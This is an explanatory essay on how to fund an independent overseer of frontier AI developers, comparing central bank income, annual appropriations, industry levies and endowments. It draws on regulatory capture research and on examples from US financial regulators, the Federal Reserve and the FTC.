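# How to Pay for an Independent AI Overseer: Central Bank Income, Public Budgets and Industry Levies

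## How a watchdog's budget becomes a means of control

An AI overseer is a public or publicly backed body that examines frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and can act on what it finds. It needs money for examiners who understand the models, computing power to test them and lawyers to defend its decisions. Governments have already had to fund oversight of banks, medicines and nuclear plants. Some watchdogs depend on money that a legislature approves each year, others charge the firms they examine, and central banks use the income they earn from issuing money.

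The choice of funding source affects more than who bears the cost, because whoever can cut an overseer's money can weaken it without changing its legal powers. This matters most for a body that works by inspection. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should supervise AI companies, which means giving staff the power to demand information and wide discretion in how they use it. A written rule still binds firms, at least on paper, after the agency behind it has shrunk, but inspections stop if the agency can't afford to carry them out.

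The most direct way to control an agency through its budget is to change the total. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, studied ten charges in six agencies for *Federal User Fees* (2015) and found that the amount raised can determine how often, how much and how promptly an agency regulates. Legislators can also attach conditions, so an agency can keep its whole budget but be unable to spend it on a task that someone powerful opposes. According to *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators*, a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, members can use a line item, the text of a spending bill or the accompanying committee report to encourage, require or forbid particular activities, including writing new rules.

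### The kinds of money

An appropriation is a law that lets a public body spend a stated sum, or draw on a stated source, for a stated purpose. Legislatures usually pass appropriations every year. According to GAO's 2005 glossary of the federal budget, an appropriation is authority to commit money, not cash set aside, and one-year authority cannot be used for new commitments after the fiscal year ends. Congress can also grant permanent authority, which continues without a further vote.

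A levy is a compulsory charge on a class of supervised firms to pay for their supervision (US bank regulators call it an assessment). A user fee is a charge for a particular service, such as reviewing an application. Some agencies collect both. When GAO studied the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2015, the commission billed licensees by the hour for licensing and inspection and also charged them an annual sum towards its other costs. A levy brings in a steadier income than user fees, which can swing with the number of applications. It also need not depend on how much supervision a firm receives. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, charges each bank partly according to its assets, regardless of how many hours examiners spend there.

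Neither charge counts as a tax under congressional rules if the class of payers benefits from the service or is subject to the regulation, and the money supports that activity rather than government in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections* describes the test as a reasonable connection between the payers and the agency.

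Firms pay membership dues to a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that polices its own members under a public agency's supervision. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. Finally, a body may have income of its own that comes from neither a legislature nor fees on the firms it supervises. The main example is seigniorage, which a central bank receives because it earns more on the assets it holds against the money it issues than that money costs it.

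### Four questions for any arrangement

These names do not settle who has power over the overseer. For that one has to ask:

1. Who pays?
2. Who sets the amount?
3. Who can cut it, and how fast?
4. Who checks the spending, and who keeps any surplus?

Answers to the second question vary widely, even among agencies that all charge the firms they regulate. GAO found that Congress had set in law the exact fee for each pesticide application to the Environmental Protection Agency. For tobacco, Congress fixed the yearly total and a formula for dividing it among classes of product. It told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover about 90 percent of its appropriation from licensees, but let the commission decide how to divide the charges among them. The OCC had the most freedom, since it set both its total income and its rates.

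How quickly funding can be cut matters because an overseer can plan for a cut that takes years to pass, but not for one that arrives in the middle of an investigation. A yearly appropriation can shrink at the next vote or not be passed at all. The stopgap law that has kept American agencies running this autumn expires on December 11, 2026, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported in November that negotiators had settled neither the amounts nor the protective conditions for the science agencies. Even after a vote, the White House's Office of Management and Budget apportions an agency's money, dividing it by quarter, by project or both, and the agency may not commit more than its portion. By contrast, legislators would normally have to pass a new law to cut a permanent levy that the agency sets for itself.

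A rule that protects an agency's public funding can also make it lose money quickly. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration had to refund its prescription drug fees unless Congress also appropriated at least a set amount of public money for the agency's salaries and expenses. Such a floor stops legislators from quietly replacing public money with the industry's, but if they appropriated less than the floor, the agency would lose its industry fees as well as public money.

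People disagree about how much checking a fee-funded agency needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* records a concern that fees dilute Congress's power and let agencies bypass its regular scrutiny. Surpluses are part of the same dispute, because an agency that keeps its unspent money can build a reserve for a bad year but can also grow without seeking approval.

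### Who pays and who controls

Suppose a law creates an AI overseer and makes five developers pay its whole cost in equal shares. The overseer asks for $100 million for the coming year, but the legislature allows it only $60 million. Each developer now pays $12 million instead of $20 million, the overseer has to cut its planned spending by two-fifths, and taxpayers save nothing. A developer that wanted a weaker overseer would therefore do better to lobby the legislature than to dispute its bill with the overseer.

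The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets, works very much like this. Congress decides most of its budget each year, and the SEC then sets its fees to bring in roughly that amount. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets, also gets its budget from Congress, but the money comes from general taxation. The Congressional Research Service notes that cutting the CFTC's budget frees money for other agencies in the same spending bill, while cutting the SEC's does not, so the CFTC may face slightly more pressure. The source of funding therefore has some effect even where the same people set the budget, though a smaller one than the phrase "industry-funded" suggests.

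The table puts the four questions to four American financial regulators, using the Congressional Research Service's account.

| Regulator | Who pays | Who sets the amount | What a cut from outside takes | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFTC | Taxpayers | Congress, yearly | A yearly vote | None of its own to keep |
| SEC | Exchanges, brokers' body and companies that file with it | Congress, yearly, apart from a reserve fund | A yearly vote | Goes to the Treasury, apart from the reserve fund |
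| OCC | The banks it supervises | The OCC | A new law | The OCC keeps it |
| Federal Reserve | Nobody directly; it earns income on its assets | The Federal Reserve | A new law | Most goes to the Treasury |

Industry money funds both the SEC and the OCC, but their funding arrangements otherwise have little in common. They can differ because an agency needs one legal authority to charge a fee and another to spend the proceeds, and Congress can grant the first without the second. According to GAO's glossary, even when an agency may spend its collections without a further vote, yearly appropriation acts often limit how much of them it may use.

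### What counts as capture

The usual objection to letting firms pay for their regulator is regulatory capture, in which the regulator's decisions gradually come to favour the firms it regulates. *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, is the most famous source of this objection. It argues that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit. Unlike a private firm, the state can compel people, and an industry may use that power to keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Cash subsidies are less attractive to an industry because new firms enter and share them.

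For example, Stigler compared the weight limits that 48 states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where trucks competed less with trains because railway hauls were long. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the line between them.

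Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A fiftieth-anniversary reassessment in ProMarket, an online magazine on competition and regulation, treats the article's central thesis as Stigler's clearest overstatement. His method is a more serious problem. He held that one should deduce a regulation's true purpose from its effects, but nearly every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them whether or not the regulator has been captured.

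Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. On their definition capture occurs when regulation, as written or as applied, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges it should do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
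- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to bring this about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

This standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may miss some real cases. One of the field's favourite examples fails it. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer made a prediction. They consider the American airline regulator of the 1970s the closest thing to a full demonstration, but even that case lacks firm proof of the third element.

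The first element is also hard to prove. Engstrom (2013) stresses that any charge of capture depends on what the regulator would have done had it served the public, which is difficult to know. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, offers a workable yardstick, the public interest as Congress has expressed it in statute. For an AI overseer, that would mean comparing its conduct with the duties in its founding law. If the law is vague about those duties, nobody will be able to show capture or rule it out.

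Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, but under strong capture it would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced entirely. Firms may seek either stricter or weaker rules. Stigler worried about rules that shut out newcomers, while much of the more recent concern is about what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Large AI developers could in principle want either examinations too weak to delay a product or requirements so costly that smaller rivals cannot meet them.

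Money is only one of the routes by which firms can bring this about. A firm that pays an overseer might threaten to withhold or contest its payments, or the overseer might come to regard its largest payer as a customer. Other routes have nothing to do with who pays:

- Staff may go easy on a company that could later hire them. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left for a senior job at a regulated company just over a year later. They call capture plausible in such a case, and insist that plausible is a long way from proved.
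- The overseer may depend on the firms for its facts, and so see only what they choose to show it. Examiners may also absorb the industry's assumptions simply by spending their days with its people, which Carpenter and Moss discuss as cultural capture.
- Firms may lobby, contribute to campaigns, or threaten an agency with lawsuits and political retaliation.

Taking the firms' money out of the overseer's budget blocks the first route but leaves these open, and it could widen one of them. If public funding provides less than the levy it replaces, the overseer can run fewer tests of its own and has to rely more on the developers' results.

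The strict definition also leaves out two things that should worry anyone designing an overseer's budget. First, the overseer's managers might go easy on a developer because they fear for next year's income, even if the developer has never said a word to them. By Carpenter and Moss's test this is not capture, since the firm did nothing, but the developer still gets lenient treatment. Second, a legislature might halve the overseer's budget after an election fought partly on the issue. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that starts inside an agency. That seems right, but the overseer still loses half its budget. GAO's *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015) puts the concern about fees more modestly, as whether an agency ever appears to favour a business because of what that business pays. The study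 examined how agencies set, collect, use and review their fees, but did not measure whether the fees change decisions.

### The choice for AI

Existing government bodies are poorly suited to detecting the risks of the most capable models or judging developers' safeguards, according to the law scholar Kevin Frazier's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), so somebody will have to pay for new capacity. American politicians have begun to choose an approach. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the federal AI standards centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In July the administration was considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI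 Models* (2026).

There are four competing proposals for funding the overseer. The first is to give it its own income, like a central bank's, so that nobody votes on its budget each year. The second is to fund it through annual appropriations, whose defenders argue that a body with power over private companies should account for its money to elected representatives. The third is to charge developers a compulsory levy but keep the overseer a public body. The fourth is for the industry to both fund the overseer and help run it.

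## The case for an income of its own: how central banks pay their way

The Federal Reserve can set its budget without a vote in Congress because it has its own earnings. An AI overseer would need earnings too for the same protection, and whether it could get them depends on how central banks earn theirs.

### Notes, bonds and reserves

When a commercial bank needs banknotes for its customers, it buys them from the central bank. The central bank holds government bonds against the notes it has issued. It pays no interest on the notes, so its profit from issuing them, called seigniorage, is what the bonds earn less the small cost of printing.

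Economists measure it in two ways. The cash-flow measure takes the new money issued during a year and divides it by the price level, so that the answer reflects what the money will buy:

seigniorage = ΔM / P

The interest measure takes the interest that the issuer saves because people hold its money without asking for any:

seigniorage = i × M / P

M is the stock of money, ΔM its change over the year, P the price level and i the interest rate on bonds. Suppose a central bank issues 1,000 billion of notes in one year and none afterwards, while prices stay level and bonds pay 4 percent. On the cash-flow measure, it gains 1,000 billion that year and nothing afterwards. On the interest measure, it gains 40 billion every year forever, which is worth 1,000 billion today when discounted at 4 percent. The two measures therefore agree over the long run, though they can differ widely in any single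 year. The interest measure is the useful one for a budget, because a central bank normally keeps the bonds and spends only what they earn.

If the bank's running costs are 5 billion, it has 35 billion left to hand to the treasury. Many central banks have since taken on a second, much larger business. They bought bonds to push down long-term interest rates. They paid with reserves, which are deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank. Unlike notes, reserves usually earn interest, at a rate that moves with monetary policy. The table adds 3,000 billion of reserves to the example.

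| Item | Balance (bn) | Interest rate | Yearly income or cost (bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonds held against notes | 1,000 | 4% | +40 |
| Notes | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Running costs | | | −5 |
| Result with notes alone | | | +35 |
| Bonds bought with reserves | 3,000 | 2% | +60 |
| Reserves | 3,000 | 4.5% | −135 |
| Result with reserves added | | | −40 |

The bank now loses 40 billion a year, almost none of it because of running costs. It can still pay its staff, because it pays them in money it creates. On payday it adds the wages to the reserve accounts of the employees' own banks, which credit the employees. Over the year it pays out 140 billion in interest and running costs and takes in 100 billion from its bonds, so commercial banks end the year with 40 billion more in reserves. At 4.5 percent, those extra reserves will cost the bank another 1.8 billion a year. If the rate on reserves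 fell below about 3.2 percent, the loss would disappear even if the bank sold no bonds.

An ordinary agency can't carry on like this, because its cheques bounce once its account is empty. A central bank can create money to cover its losses, but if they outgrow any income it can expect, it has to keep doing so and may lose control of inflation.

### The Federal Reserve's profits and losses

The Federal Reserve has a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, which hold the bonds and earn the interest. Under the Federal Reserve Act, the Board charges the Reserve Banks twice a year for its expected expenses, and this money is neither government funds nor appropriated money. The Reserve Banks pay their own costs from the same earnings. According to the Congressional Research Service, they then pay legally required dividends to their shareholders, which are commercial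 banks, and send the rest to the Treasury as general revenue.

This worked without trouble for about a century. As late as 2008, Stella and Lonnberg, then on the staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reported in *Issues in Central Bank Finance and Independence* that the Federal Reserve had made a profit every year since 1915.

After the pandemic, the Federal Reserve's balance sheet reached $8.9 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*. The Fed raised short-term interest rates between March 2022 and July 2023 to bring down inflation, and was soon paying more interest on reserves than it earned on its bonds. Its net income was negative from September 2022 to November 2025, and remittances fell close to zero for the first time since 1934. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Says Operating Losses Down in 2025 as Interest Expenses Fell* (2026) reports losses of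 $77.6 billion in 2024 and $18.7 billion in 2025.

The Federal Reserve records these losses as a "deferred asset", a misleading name because nobody owes it the money. The figure is the amount of future profit that the Reserve Banks may keep before they must resume payments to the Treasury. A private company would have to subtract such losses from its capital, and enough of them would make it insolvent, but the Federal Reserve's own accounting rules leave its capital unchanged.

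The recovery has been slow. Reuters' *Fed data suggests central bank has stopped losing money* (2025) reported that the deferred asset began to shrink in November 2025, from $243.8 billion. In late March 2026 it was back at $244 billion, although by then three of the twelve Reserve Banks had positive income and were sending money to the Treasury again, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Federal Reserve's second-quarter accounts (2026) were much better, with net income of $12.7 billion, against a loss of $6.2 billion a year earlier, and a deferred asset of $235.5 billion at the end of June. By August 26 the deferred asset was $233.5 billion, no lower than four weeks before, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED data series *Liabilities and Capital* (2026).

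The Federal Reserve kept spending while it was losing money. In the first half of 2025 the Reserve Banks lost $13.8 billion, yet they paid $2.2 billion in salaries and benefits and $1.3 billion for the Board's expenses and the cost of currency. They also paid $245 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress had chosen to fund from the Federal Reserve's earnings. An agency that depended on a yearly vote would have struggled to explain such a loss to an appropriations committee. The public still bore the cost, because the Treasury went without remittances it would otherwise have received.

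### Why let a central bank pay for itself?

In 1996, the economists Broaddus and Goodfriend, quoted by Stella and Lonnberg, argued that Congress had long recognised that future legislators might be tempted to make the Federal Reserve help pay for federal spending by creating money, which would cause inflation. They said Congress therefore let the bank fund itself with the interest from its securities. Legislators who want lower interest rates can still complain in public, but they cannot hold up the salaries of the people who set those rates.

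European law goes further. The European Central Bank's forerunner held that a national central bank is not independent if it cannot secure the means to do its job, even if the law declares it independent. In 2002, according to Stella and Lonnberg, the European Commission found Swedish legislation incompatible with the treaty because it defined the financial relationship between the state and the central bank too loosely to guarantee the bank adequate resources.

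The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, described access to resources as "an important source of independence, or of influence, depending on who has control" in *Financial resources and their management*, a chapter written during the financial crisis of 2008. The chapter also shows how easily seigniorage used to cover central banks' costs. BIS staff estimated the interest rate at which investment income would just cover operating costs for a number of central banks. In 2003 it was 0.17 percent for Japan, 0.5 percent for Canada and 0.53 percent for Sweden. (The imaginary bank above, before it took on reserves, also breaks even at 0.5 percent.) If people had held half as many banknotes, most of these figures would have roughly doubled but remained well below the interest rates of the time.

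Part of this argument carries over to AI. If an overseer is about to report that a developer's new model is unsafe, a legislator whose district is home to that developer could want the report delayed as much as a finance minister wants an interest rate cut. The legislator has one less way to apply pressure if the overseer's funding does not depend on the legislator's vote.

A central bank's ordinary work of issuing money produces an income. Testing AI models earns nothing unless somebody agrees to pay for the tests, so an overseer could have a central bank's legal freedom to set its own budget and still have no money to fund it.

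### Slack, losses and promises from the treasury

The BIS chapter acknowledges that a central bank with ample seigniorage faces hardly any budget constraint to make it use resources well. Because the bank does not aim at profit, nobody can judge its spending by the return. Its managers have to judge instead whether the money led to better policy, which is seldom easy.

Ample income may also lead central banks to take on work that has little to do with central banking. When the chapter was written, about 1,200 of the Bank of France's 15,000 staff ran a commission on household debt. The BIS found that central banks often covered such side activities out of balance-sheet income instead of charging for them. Those that started charging generally found that it made them focus more on efficiency. Others compared their costs with those of private firms, or brought in outside experts to review their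 research.

Central banks have to compete with private finance for staff, so they pay more than other public bodies. The BIS warns that a central bank that seems to have plenty of money while the rest of government cuts back may invite the interference that its income was meant to prevent. An AI overseer would compete for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world, so it would probably meet resentment sooner than a central bank would.

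Central banks can also lose money. Stella and Lonnberg describe central banks in Latin America that rescued failing commercial banks and spent decades paying for it. Uruguay's central bank lost an average of about 3 percent of national income a year in the late 1980s, and Costa Rica's made losses for more than two decades. Such a bank can always pay its bills in its own currency, but it may lose the ability to carry out its policy, because raising interest rates to fight inflation also raises the cost of its own debt. Stella and Lonnberg call this policy insolvency, as distinct from technical insolvency.

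Governments frequently gave their central banks no real help in time, Stella and Lonnberg found when they reviewed 135 central bank laws and the record of what treasuries had done. They were testing the reply of some economists that a central bank's own finances hardly matter because the government can use its power to tax to support the bank. The laws differed sharply on the state's liability. Iceland's treasury guaranteed all the central bank's obligations, while Lithuania's law declared that the state was not liable for them.

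Government help for a central bank can be worth almost nothing. In 1997 the Honduran government covered its central bank's accumulated losses with a bond whose face value was 1.1 percent of national income. The bond paid no interest and fell due after fifty years, and Stella and Lonnberg calculated that it was worth 0.0006 percent of national income. In Hungary, revaluation losses made up 37 percent of the central bank's recorded assets at the end of 1995, but the bank was still paying profits to the finance ministry.

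This evidence comes mostly from poorer countries with weak public finances, and Stella and Lonnberg say that the Federal Reserve is in a different position. It is still relevant to AI oversight, because a law could easily promise that the treasury will make up any shortfall in an overseer's income. That promise would do very little for the overseer if the payment still needed a vote.

### How far the freedom goes

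Some central banks have their own income but don't decide how to spend it. In a 2005 BIS survey of 34 central banks, about a quarter had budgets that an outside body, such as parliament or the finance ministry, had to approve or could veto or amend. The People's Bank of China passed all its revenue to the government, which then paid its expenses. In New Zealand and Britain, the government agreed a five-year spending limit and the central bank planned each year's budget within it. Such a limit makes it harder to punish a central bank for a single decision through its budget. It doesn't require a special source of income, so a tax-funded AI overseer could have one too.

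Legislatures can also change how much of its income a central bank may keep. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fed's Balance Sheet and Quantitative Tightening*, Congress capped the surplus that the Federal Reserve may hold and then lowered the cap, to $6.825 billion, to offset the cost of unrelated laws. The money Congress took was tiny beside the Federal Reserve's balance sheet, and losing it did not threaten the Federal Reserve's work. But Goodfriend had pointed out in 1994 that if Congress took enough, the Federal Reserve would be left with too little interest income and would have to ask for appropriations or create money to cover its expenses.

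The economist Willem Buiter drew the cynical conclusion that a determined treasury with popular support can overcome any law or constitution that protects a central bank's assets. Stella and Lonnberg agree that this is true in the long run, but they answer that legal protection is still useful for a time, which they estimate at three to five years where people broadly agree on independence. Any funding law for an AI overseer seems likely to give about the same protection. It can keep an investigation funded through a bad year, but it cannot stop a lasting majority from abolishing the body.

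Finally, central banks charge the banks they supervise more often than many people assume. The BIS found such charges less common where the central bank was the supervisor than where a separate agency was, but Slovenia's central bank recovered close to the full cost of supervision, and those of Ireland, the Netherlands and the Philippines recovered part of it. The European Central Bank, which took over supervision of the euro area's banks in 2014, funds that work with yearly fees from the banks, and larger and riskier banks pay more.

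The Bank of England is the weakest example of a self-financing central bank, because it hands all its seigniorage to the government and gets most of its funding from the financial industry. For years it required commercial banks to deposit money with it at no interest, and paid for its policy work with the income from investing those deposits. When bond yields fell, the scheme raised too little. Since March 2024 the Bank has instead charged commercial banks a yearly levy to cover the cost of its monetary policy and financial stability work. Its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, collects separate fees.

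The Federal Reserve charges the largest bank holding companies for the cost of supervising them and passes the money to the Treasury. Because these payments add nothing to the examiners' budget, examiners have no financial reason to please the banks. The arrangement works only because the Federal Reserve has other income.

### What an AI overseer could use instead

The overseer in the earlier example wanted $100 million a year. Four sources might give it an income that neither the legislature nor the developers renew each year.

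An endowment is the closest equivalent to a central bank's own income. To spend $100 million a year by drawing 4 percent of its fund, the overseer would need $2.5 billion at the start. A government that borrowed the $2.5 billion at 4 percent would pay $100 million a year in interest, the same amount as a yearly appropriation. An endowment therefore saves taxpayers nothing, but it protects the overseer's funding from the annual vote.

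The endowment would have to be far larger if the overseer's costs grew quickly, which is likely because it would have to rent computing power to test each new generation of models. If costs grew 20 percent a year, the overseer would need about $250 million after five years, and the endowment would cover only two-fifths of that. Bad markets are easier to handle, because the endowment could pay out an average of several years' income, as some Nordic central banks do, so that one bad year would have little effect on the budget.

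An endowment creates the mildest incentives of the four, provided its holdings are chosen carefully. A broad fund of American shares would make the overseer part-owner of Google's parent company and of Nvidia, which sells AI developers the chips they train models on. Government bonds would avoid this. A legislature looking for money could still take some of the $2.5 billion, as Congress did with the Federal Reserve's surplus.

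Licence revenue looks more like seigniorage, which also depends on a legal privilege, the monopoly on issuing legal tender. The state could require a licence to train the most capable models and let the overseer keep the proceeds. If it set the price to match the overseer's costs, five developers would pay $20 million each, and the licence would in effect be a levy. To raise much more, the state would have to auction a limited number of licences. Developers would bid high because the limit keeps rivals out, which is the use of state power that Stigler warned about.

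Auction revenue is also irregular, arriving perhaps once in several years, and it stops if developers stop training new frontier models. Worse, an overseer that keeps the proceeds loses money whenever it refuses a licence. American law avoids most of this problem in radio frequency auctions by letting the Federal Communications Commission keep only enough to cover the cost of running them. The rest goes to the Treasury.

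A share of fines is the least reliable source of income. If the overseer kept a tenth of all penalties, developers would have to pay $1 billion in fines every year to cover its costs, and it would run out of money if they behaved well. Its staff would also have reason to look for offences that carry large penalties instead of helping developers fix faults before they caused harm, and to accept cash settlements when changing the model would do more good. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, may keep only enough of the fines it collects to cover its enforcement costs and must pass the rest to the Treasury. The same rule would suit an AI overseer.

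Shares in the developers could bring in the most money. One percent of a company worth $500 billion is $5 billion, twice the endowment above. But fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the overseer would have to sell shares to pay its staff, and it would get the least for them when the industry was in trouble.

The incentive is also the worst of the four. If the overseer found a serious danger in that company's newest model, and publishing the finding cut the share price by a fifth, the overseer would lose $1 billion, or ten years of its budget. It would also hold confidential information about a company whose shares it had to trade, and rivals in which it held no stake would doubt that it treated them fairly. The BIS raises a milder form of this worry about central banks that buy private assets, since their purchases can favour some borrowers over others. A separate public fund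 could hold the shares and pay the overseer a fixed sum, but the fund would need another source of money when the shares fell.

An endowment is therefore the only one of the four that could safely fund an overseer's whole budget, but it is also the hardest to obtain, because a legislature would have to hand over decades of funding in one vote. A smaller fund is more realistic. With $200 million, the overseer could run for two years after its other funding stopped, which is long enough to finish most investigations and for an election to take place.

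Stella and Lonnberg's scheme for central banks could be a model for backing such a reserve. The bank first uses its own capital, which requires no one's approval. If that runs out, the treasury transfers money that the legislature approved in advance. The legislature has to vote again only if the shortfall is larger still. Stella and Lonnberg knew of just three countries, Kenya, Malawi and New Zealand, whose laws contained any element of the advance approval, so legislators apparently dislike giving it.

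## The case for annual appropriations

Legislators who refuse to fund an agency in advance keep a power over it that they would struggle to replace. They can summon its head to a hearing, but the head does not have to change anything as a result. They can amend its founding law, but that takes a majority in both chambers and, in the United States, usually a president willing to sign. Under annual appropriations, the agency's money stops unless a majority votes for it, so each year its supporters need a majority, rather than its critics.

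### The power of the purse

Under the US Constitution, no money may leave the Treasury "but in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". The law professor Kate Stith built the modern argument on that clause in *Congress' Power of the Purse* (1988). She argued that money a government body receives from any source is public money, and that no official may spend it without the legislature's authority. On this view, an AI overseer would need Congress's approval to spend the proceeds of a levy on AI developers, just as it would to spend income tax revenue.

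An essay for the National Constitution Center, a museum and education body in Philadelphia, makes a similar case. Since the first Congress, lawmakers have usually approved operating funds one year at a time. The essay raises few concerns about permanent funding with a fixed purpose, such as interest on the national debt. It raises more about agencies that combine permanent funding with broad discretion, because Congress then approves spending without really deciding what it is for.

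An AI overseer would probably have that kind of discretion. Nobody drafting its law in 2026 could list the tests it should run on the models of 2030, so its mandate would have to be roughly to find serious dangers and respond to them. A yearly vote would make legislators review how it had used that discretion, including which releases it had delayed and whether the dangers turned out to be real.

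DeMuth and Greve (2016), in *Agency Finance in the Age of Executive Government*, describe what happens when Congress gives up annual control over an agency's spending. In November 2014, opponents of President Obama's changes to immigration policy announced that they would use the immigration agency's next appropriation to block the changes. They had to withdraw the threat a few days later because application fees, including $985 for a green card, covered nearly all of the agency's budget, and it could spend them without a yearly vote. Congress could still have tried to pass a law against the policy, but Obama could have vetoed it.

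Another of their examples involves far more money. The Federal Communications Commission's operating budget, about $500 million at the time, went through Congress every year. Its subsidies for telephone and internet service did not, because a charge on phone companies' revenue paid for them. The charge raised about $8.8 billion a year, and the commission reset its rate every quarter. In 2014 and 2015, the rate ranged from 15.7 to 17.4 percent.

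DeMuth and Greve also worry about later voters. A party that briefly controls both Congress and the White House can give a new agency its own income, which makes the agency harder for the next majority to control. They explain the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau this way. Nobody publishes systematic accounts of what agencies raise for themselves, and DeMuth and Greve call their own picture "sketchy and tentative". They show that some agencies avoid the yearly vote, but they don't compare how well such agencies do their work.

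History supports the argument less than one might expect. Chabot (2024) found in *The Founders' Purse* that early Congresses used standing funds from independent sources to pay a majority of federal officers, many of them in the customs service. The commission that bought back federal debt also directed its own funding, which had no fixed limit. American law does not require a yearly vote today either, since the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) accepted the consumer bureau's standing funds as an appropriation.

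Requiring a vote on all spending would also cause practical problems. Kosar (2023) examines a proposal to hold agencies' fees, fines and penalties in the Treasury until Congress appropriates them, and warns that it could delay payments to victims of crime. The case for annual votes therefore depends on whether they make agencies behave better.

### What a budget vote does to an agency

If legislators control an agency, its work should change when the legislators change. Weingast and Moran (1983) tested this in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* using the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. By 1979 the FTC had a reputation for being out of control. It had tried to restrict advertising aimed at children and had sued the largest oil producers. Congress responded with angry hearings and new limits on the agency's powers.

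Weingast and Moran measured the politics of the FTC's Senate subcommittee using the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gives each senator. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, their magazine article about the research, reports that these scores alone predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC matters. Weingast and Moran compared the scores with the mix of cases that the FTC brought between 1964 and 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses.

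The confrontation of 1979 fits this pattern. Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. The subcommittee's average score fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the Senate average fell from 46 to 38. The FTC was still working on cases that the old members had encouraged. Weingast and Moran conclude that it had been following Congress until those members left.

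They also explain why such control is hard to see. An agency that expects its appropriations subcommittee to reward or punish it will adjust in advance, so Congress will seldom need to hold a hearing or cut a budget. To an outsider, this would look much like Congress having lost interest.

The study is only indirect evidence for annual appropriations, though. It tracked senators' preferences, and senators influenced the FTC through appointments and legislation as well as through its budget. The consumer movement of those years may also have influenced both the senators and the commission. Thirteen years of cases from one agency aren't enough to separate these causes.

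The findings are also a problem for the democratic argument. Weingast and Moran complained that agencies obey their committees too well, and that a committee may be quite unrepresentative of Congress as a whole. The few legislators who handled an AI overseer's budget could easily include some whose constituents work for the developers.

Carpenter (1996), in *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation*, tested whether budget cuts influence an agency because it can no longer afford to act or because they signal to its managers that someone powerful is displeased. The paper's statistical model describes an agency that learns from successive budget changes as news of them passes through layers of management. Presidents and congressional committees exerted control through this signal, and limits on the agency's total resources did not explain their control.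 More hierarchical agencies responded more slowly, which makes the budget a less effective way to control them.

Suppose the overseer with a $100 million budget delays a popular model and receives $97 million the following year. The lost money alone would lead it to drop a few tests. If Carpenter is right, its managers may also take the cut as a signal and hesitate over the next delay, even though they could easily afford it. Supporters of annual votes can welcome this, because it lets Congress correct an agency without crippling it. But the signal works just as well for a legislator doing a developer a favour, and a small new overseer with few layers of management would pick it up quickly.

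### When firms pay and Congress still votes

A government can charge the industry and keep the yearly vote, as Congress does with the SEC. Most of the money comes from a small fee on share sales. For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, Congress voted $2.149 billion. According to the SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2026), its staff expected about $104.1 trillion of sales in the part of the year when the new fee would apply. They divided one figure by the other:

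$2.149 billion / $104.1 trillion ≈ $20.60 per million dollars of sales

The fee on a $10,000 sale is therefore about 21 cents. The SEC cannot increase its budget by collecting more fees when trading is heavy. The SEC (2025) cut the fee to zero when it expected to have collected its whole 2025 appropriation by mid-May of that year. Atkins (2025), the SEC's chairman, described the arrangement to Congress as "deficit neutral".

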